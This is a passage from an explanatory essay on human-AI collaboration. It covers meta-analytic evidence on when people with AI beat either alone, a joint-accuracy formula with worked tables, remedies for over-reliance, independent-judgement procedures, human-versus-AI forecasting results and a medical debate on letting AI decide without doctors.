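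As in the earlier analysis done by hand, people did better with generative AI than without it (g = 0.53), but people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.35). The second figure comes from only 171 effect sizes, because most experiments didn't test the AI alone. The agents could also have missed studies or misread statistics, and the researchers checked just 30 papers at each stage. However, the match with the earlier analysis is some reassurance, and results from a second agent, built on a different family of models, largely matched the first agent's.

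Both augmentation and synergy were greater when people and AI divided the work, for instance by handling different subtasks. This finding is also a correlation, since researchers may divide the work mainly on tasks that are easy to divide. The 2024 analysis had found only three experiments that assigned subtasks in advance. An audit firm could do this by having software compare every invoice with its purchase order while an auditor examines the assumptions behind the valuations, so neither would have to review the other's whole decision.

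A conversation may also work better than one-way advice. Riedl and Weidmann (2026), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, analysed answers from 667 people to multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. People alone got 55.5 per cent right and GPT-4o alone got 71 per cent. People's accuracy rose by about 24 percentage points when they could chat with GPT-4o, which put it above the model's. It rose by about 16 points with Llama-3.1-8B, a small model that scored 39 per cent by itself. People also improved on questions that the AI could not answer alone.

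The researchers then applied the same method to an older data set of 1,621 people who had received fixed advice with explanations and could not reply. In that data set, people with AI did worse than people alone on every question the AI got wrong.

The two data sets also differ in their questions, participants and AI systems, so comparing them doesn't establish that conversation protects people from over-reliance. A model may also answer better in a chat than it did when tested alone, in which case some of the apparent synergy is the AI's own ability. And the consultants who questioned GPT-4 at length mostly received a longer defence of its first answer.

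Riedl and Weidmann also found that skill at working with AI is partly separate from skill at working alone. People whose messages showed more awareness of what information the AI had and lacked performed better with it, but no better alone. A firm's best unaided analysts may therefore not be the best people to supervise an AI.

### How accuracy depends on the AI, the person and the questions

A little algebra shows why a pair can do better than the person and still do worse than the AI. Suppose the AI is right in a share *a* of cases. The person keeps a share *k* of its right answers and corrects a share *c* of its wrong ones. The pair is right when the person keeps a right answer or corrects a wrong one:

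$$\text{joint accuracy} = ak + (1-a)c$$

The under-reliance rate is 1 − *k*. With two possible answers, the over-reliance rate is 1 − *c*. With more than two, 1 − *c* also includes cases where people reject the AI's wrong answer but choose another wrong one.

In a hypothetical example, a person keeps 95 per cent of right answers and corrects 30 per cent of wrong ones. Reflective questions then make this person more critical, so they keep 93 per cent of right answers and correct 50 per cent of wrong ones.

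| AI alone | Person and AI, no questions | Person and AI, with questions |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 69.0% | 75.8% |
| 90% | 88.5% | 88.7% |
| 95% | 91.8% | 90.9% |

The weakest AI makes 40 errors in every 100 cases. The questions lead the person to correct 8 more of these errors, but also to turn about 1 right answer into a wrong one. With an AI that is right 90 per cent of the time, the person corrects 2 more errors and gets 1.8 right answers wrong, so the questions barely help. Once the AI's accuracy passes about 91 per cent, they do more harm than good. Questions that look excellent in a laboratory where the AI is often wrong can therefore look useless in an office where it rarely is, even if they affect the person in the same way.

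In the last two rows, the AI alone beats the pair with or without questions. For synergy, the person has to correct more errors than they introduce:

$$(1-a)c > a(1-k)$$

If an AI is right 90 per cent of the time, someone who overturns 5 per cent of its right answers must correct 45 per cent of its wrong ones to match its accuracy. If the AI is right 99 per cent of the time, the same person lowers accuracy even if they correct every error, because in every 100 answers they overturn about 5 right ones and have only 1 wrong one to correct. People in the bird experiment easily corrected enough errors to improve on the AI's accuracy. To reach 90 per cent, they must have corrected at least 63 per cent of its wrong answers, even if they kept all its right ones.

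*k* and *c* won't stay the same as AI improves. A better system may make fewer obvious mistakes, leaving errors that are harder to spot, and people may stop looking for errors they seldom see. Both would lower *c*. But people may also learn to overrule a good system less often, which would raise *k*.

### Which remedies help people tell right from wrong

People can lose accuracy by following the AI too often, too rarely, or in the wrong cases. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) proposes a way to measure these losses separately. The distinction matters when choosing a remedy, because making people more suspicious of all advice raises *c* but lowers *k*, whereas helping them tell right advice from wrong can raise *c* without lowering *k*.

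In an experiment reported in *Beyond Recommender* (2024), an AI devil's advocate reduced over-reliance but increased under-reliance, whether the AI performed well or badly. It seems to work mostly by making people suspicious. An AI that analysed the case without recommending an answer reduced both over-reliance and under-reliance, but only when its performance was low.

Raees and Papangelis sorted the interventions and conditions in their 22 papers by their effect on appropriate reliance:

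| Effect | Interventions and conditions |
|---|---|
| Positive | Cognitive forcing; explanations that reason from a general rule to the case; a second opinion; conditions that made mental effort worthwhile |
| Negative | Difficult tasks; a poor first impression of the AI; self-assessment; domain knowledge |
| None | Explanations by example; explanations that list the important features; showing the AI's uncertainty |

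The positive entries all give people a reason to think or something new to think about. But the table lists single results, not a pooled estimate, and most entries rest on only one or two papers. The entry on domain knowledge conflicts with the mammography trials, where experience reduced over-reliance. Participants were novices in 20 of the 22 papers, and the AI was simulated in 7. The table is more useful for deciding what to test on professionals than for deciding what to buy.

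The pooled analyses also differ on explanations. Raees and Papangelis found that the common types of explanation made no difference, while *AutoAnalysis* links explanations to better performance. These findings can both be right, because accepting advice more readily improves performance when most of the advice is right.

### Letting people and AI judge separately

An organisation can withhold the AI's advice from people instead of teaching them to judge it. Berger, Analytis and colleagues studied a procedure they call the hybrid confirmation tree in *Beyond AI advice* (2026). A person and an AI judge the same case without seeing each other's answers. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person, who also hasn't seen the AI's answer, breaks the tie.

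The researchers tested the procedure on 10 existing data sets, including decisions about skin cancer, colonoscopy images, fake videos and the risk of rearrest. It was more accurate than ordinary AI advice in all ten, by 4.45 percentage points overall. However, the source of the gain is surprising:

| When person and AI disagree | AI advice | Hybrid confirmation tree |
|---|---|---|
| AI right: final answer follows it | 34% | 71% |
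| AI wrong: final answer rejects it | 80% | 47% |

People who received advice mostly kept their first answer, so they missed many of the AI's right answers and avoided most of its wrong ones. The tie-breakers accepted more of the AI's answers, both right and wrong. The procedure therefore worked by reducing under-reliance, and it did better than advice overall because the AI was right in 77 per cent of cases. The benefit might differ in size in workplaces where people over-rely on AI.

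The joint-accuracy formula shows what independent judgement can do in theory. If two people are each right with probability *p* and everyone errs independently, the tree loses a right answer from the AI only when both people are wrong, and corrects a wrong one only when both are right:

$$k = 1-(1-p)^2 \qquad c = p^2$$

Two people who are each right 80 per cent of the time give *k* = 0.96 and *c* = 0.64. With an AI that is right 90 per cent of the time, joint accuracy is 92.8 per cent, so two people who are less accurate than the AI can still improve on it. Each person must be right more than 75 per cent of the time for this to happen. With an AI that is right 99 per cent of the time, that threshold rises to about 91 per cent.

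The assumption of independence is too optimistic, because people and AI find some of the same cases hard. That is probably why the tie-breakers rejected fewer than half of the wrong AI answers. The procedure also needs a second person in 22 to 49 per cent of cases, which makes the comparison with advice somewhat unfair, since a hospital could use that extra time to get a second opinion from another doctor with AI advice. The researchers also assembled the results from decisions that people had already made, whereas in practice a tie-breaker who knows that the first reader and the AI disagree may look more carefully.

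The procedure suits work where two people already check each case, such as reading mammograms. Berger, Analytis and colleagues suggest saving the most experienced staff for ties. It would also let junior staff practise forming their own judgement, though nobody has tested whether this preserves their skills.

### When the AI is as good as the experts

The balance between people and AI can change quickly, as it has in forecasting. The forecasting platform Metaculus regularly compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI systems. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals led by 20 points per question. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, puts their lead at 1.25 points in spring 2026 and 0.26 in summer, a statistical tie. The four best individual forecasters were still human, but professionals held only six of the top ten places, down from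 nine the season before.

ForecastBench, a benchmark from the Forecasting Research Institute, gives a similar result. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, reports that typical superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of prediction, score 68.9 and the best specialised AI systems score 68.8. Answering "50 per cent" to every question would score 50, and perfect foresight would score 100. The superforecasters answered their questions in 2024 and the AI systems answered different ones later, so the comparison depends on a statistical adjustment for difficulty.

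The 2024 meta-analysis suggests that if AI becomes more accurate than the experts, giving experts the final say will start to make the final forecasts less accurate than the AI's own. But averaging expert and AI forecasts should help most when the two are equally accurate, as with any judge and adviser. The Metaculus comparison of people and bots doesn't test combined forecasts.

These contests also cover only questions with clear answers that everyone eventually learns, so the organisers can measure who is better. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, says it is still unknown how far the success extends to other questions, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash. A compliance department that asks whether a supplier's offer would damage the company's reputation may never learn the answer, and would then have no record to show whether its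 AI had become better than its staff.

### The case for deferring more

In August 2026, the physician Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors argued in the medical journal *JAMA* that AI alone will soon provide better care than doctors who use AI, at least for tasks such as diagnosis and choosing tests. Their essay, *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, relies partly on the finding that when an AI outperforms a person, the two together do worse than the AI alone. They write that having humans correct AI errors is "likely to worsen rather than improve AI performance" (quoted in Medical Economics).

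The arithmetic supports them wherever the AI is clearly better and doctors cannot recognise its errors. The finding that people adopted the AI's right answer in only a third of disagreements also supports them. Reviews of clinical work also find little synergy. *Human-AI teaming in healthcare*, which covers 52 studies, concludes that AI helps clinicians but that the two together rarely outperform both the clinician alone and the AI alone. Clinicians gained more when they saw the AI's output from the start than when they judged first, which suggests that judging first can reduce accuracy when the advice is good. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that clinicians with LLMs did not consistently outperform LLMs alone.

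The evidence is weaker on whether AI alone would do better with real patients. epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026) points out that nearly all the evidence comes from written cases and simulations. In a written case, somebody has already examined the patient and chosen which facts to include. The surgeon in the back-pain case had to notice that walking downhill was worse than uphill before any system could use that fact. Emanuel and his co-authors themselves make an exception for radiology, where AI alone has not reliably beaten physicians. Two of the four have a financial interest in the outcome, one as chief executive of an AI clinic company and the other as an investor in that company and in OpenAI.

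### Accountability, values and rare errors

Some doctors reject the conclusion even if the AI is more accurate. John Whyte, the head of the American Medical Association, says in Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026) that "Physicians have to be in the loop". The physicians Parsons and Rodman argue that an AI cannot accept risk or take responsibility for the outcome of a treatment, however accurate it becomes, according to UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026).

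Accountability is a good reason to have a named person answer for a decision, but that person need not judge every case themselves. A hospital already answers for laboratory tests that its doctors do not repeat. But a doctor who signs whatever the AI recommends, and could not tell a good recommendation from a bad one, is only formally accountable. Someone has to understand how well the system has performed in order to decide where to use it and when to stop.

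Values are a stronger reason for keeping people involved. An AI may estimate correctly that an operation has a 70 per cent chance of relieving a patient's pain, but the patient has to decide whether that is worth the risk. For a question like Maria's about the football shirts, there may be no agreed right answer, and so no value of *a* to put into the formula. The physician Robert Wachter accepts that AI will become good at making sense of messy cases. In *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited* (2026), he objects that Emanuel and his co-authors neglect what doctors offer beyond diagnosis and choosing treatments, which he expects patients will still value.

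The process of deciding can be valuable too. Harford notes that scenario planning brings experts and decision-makers together to think about the future, and cites research in which taking part in forecasting tournaments reduced political polarisation. Similarly, a compliance team that discusses a hard case may handle the next one better, and measuring only the accuracy of the first decision would miss that benefit.

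The formula counts all mistakes equally, so it leaves out the extra harm done by rare, serious errors. Suppose an AI decides 10,000 cases and gets 100 wrong. Ten of those errors are disasters, each as harmful as 100 ordinary mistakes, so the total harm is 1,090 units. A reviewer catches five of the disasters but also changes 2 per cent of the right answers to wrong ones, adding 198 ordinary mistakes. Accuracy falls from 99 to about 97 per cent, but the harm falls to 788 units, so the reviewer is still worth having. If four of the reviewer's 198 mistakes were disasters, the benefit would vanish. The argument supports asking people to look for particular dangers, such as a bribe disguised as hospitality, more than it supports giving them a general right to overrule the AI.

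An organisation that defers to its AI on most cases still needs some independent judgement to check the AI's accuracy. If staff always see the AI's answer first, their agreement is weak evidence that it is right. A compliance department could have an experienced officer decide 50 cases a month without seeing the AI's answers, and look closely at every disagreement. This could reveal that the AI had started to misread a new gift policy, though it would not reliably catch an error that occurs once in 1,000 cases.
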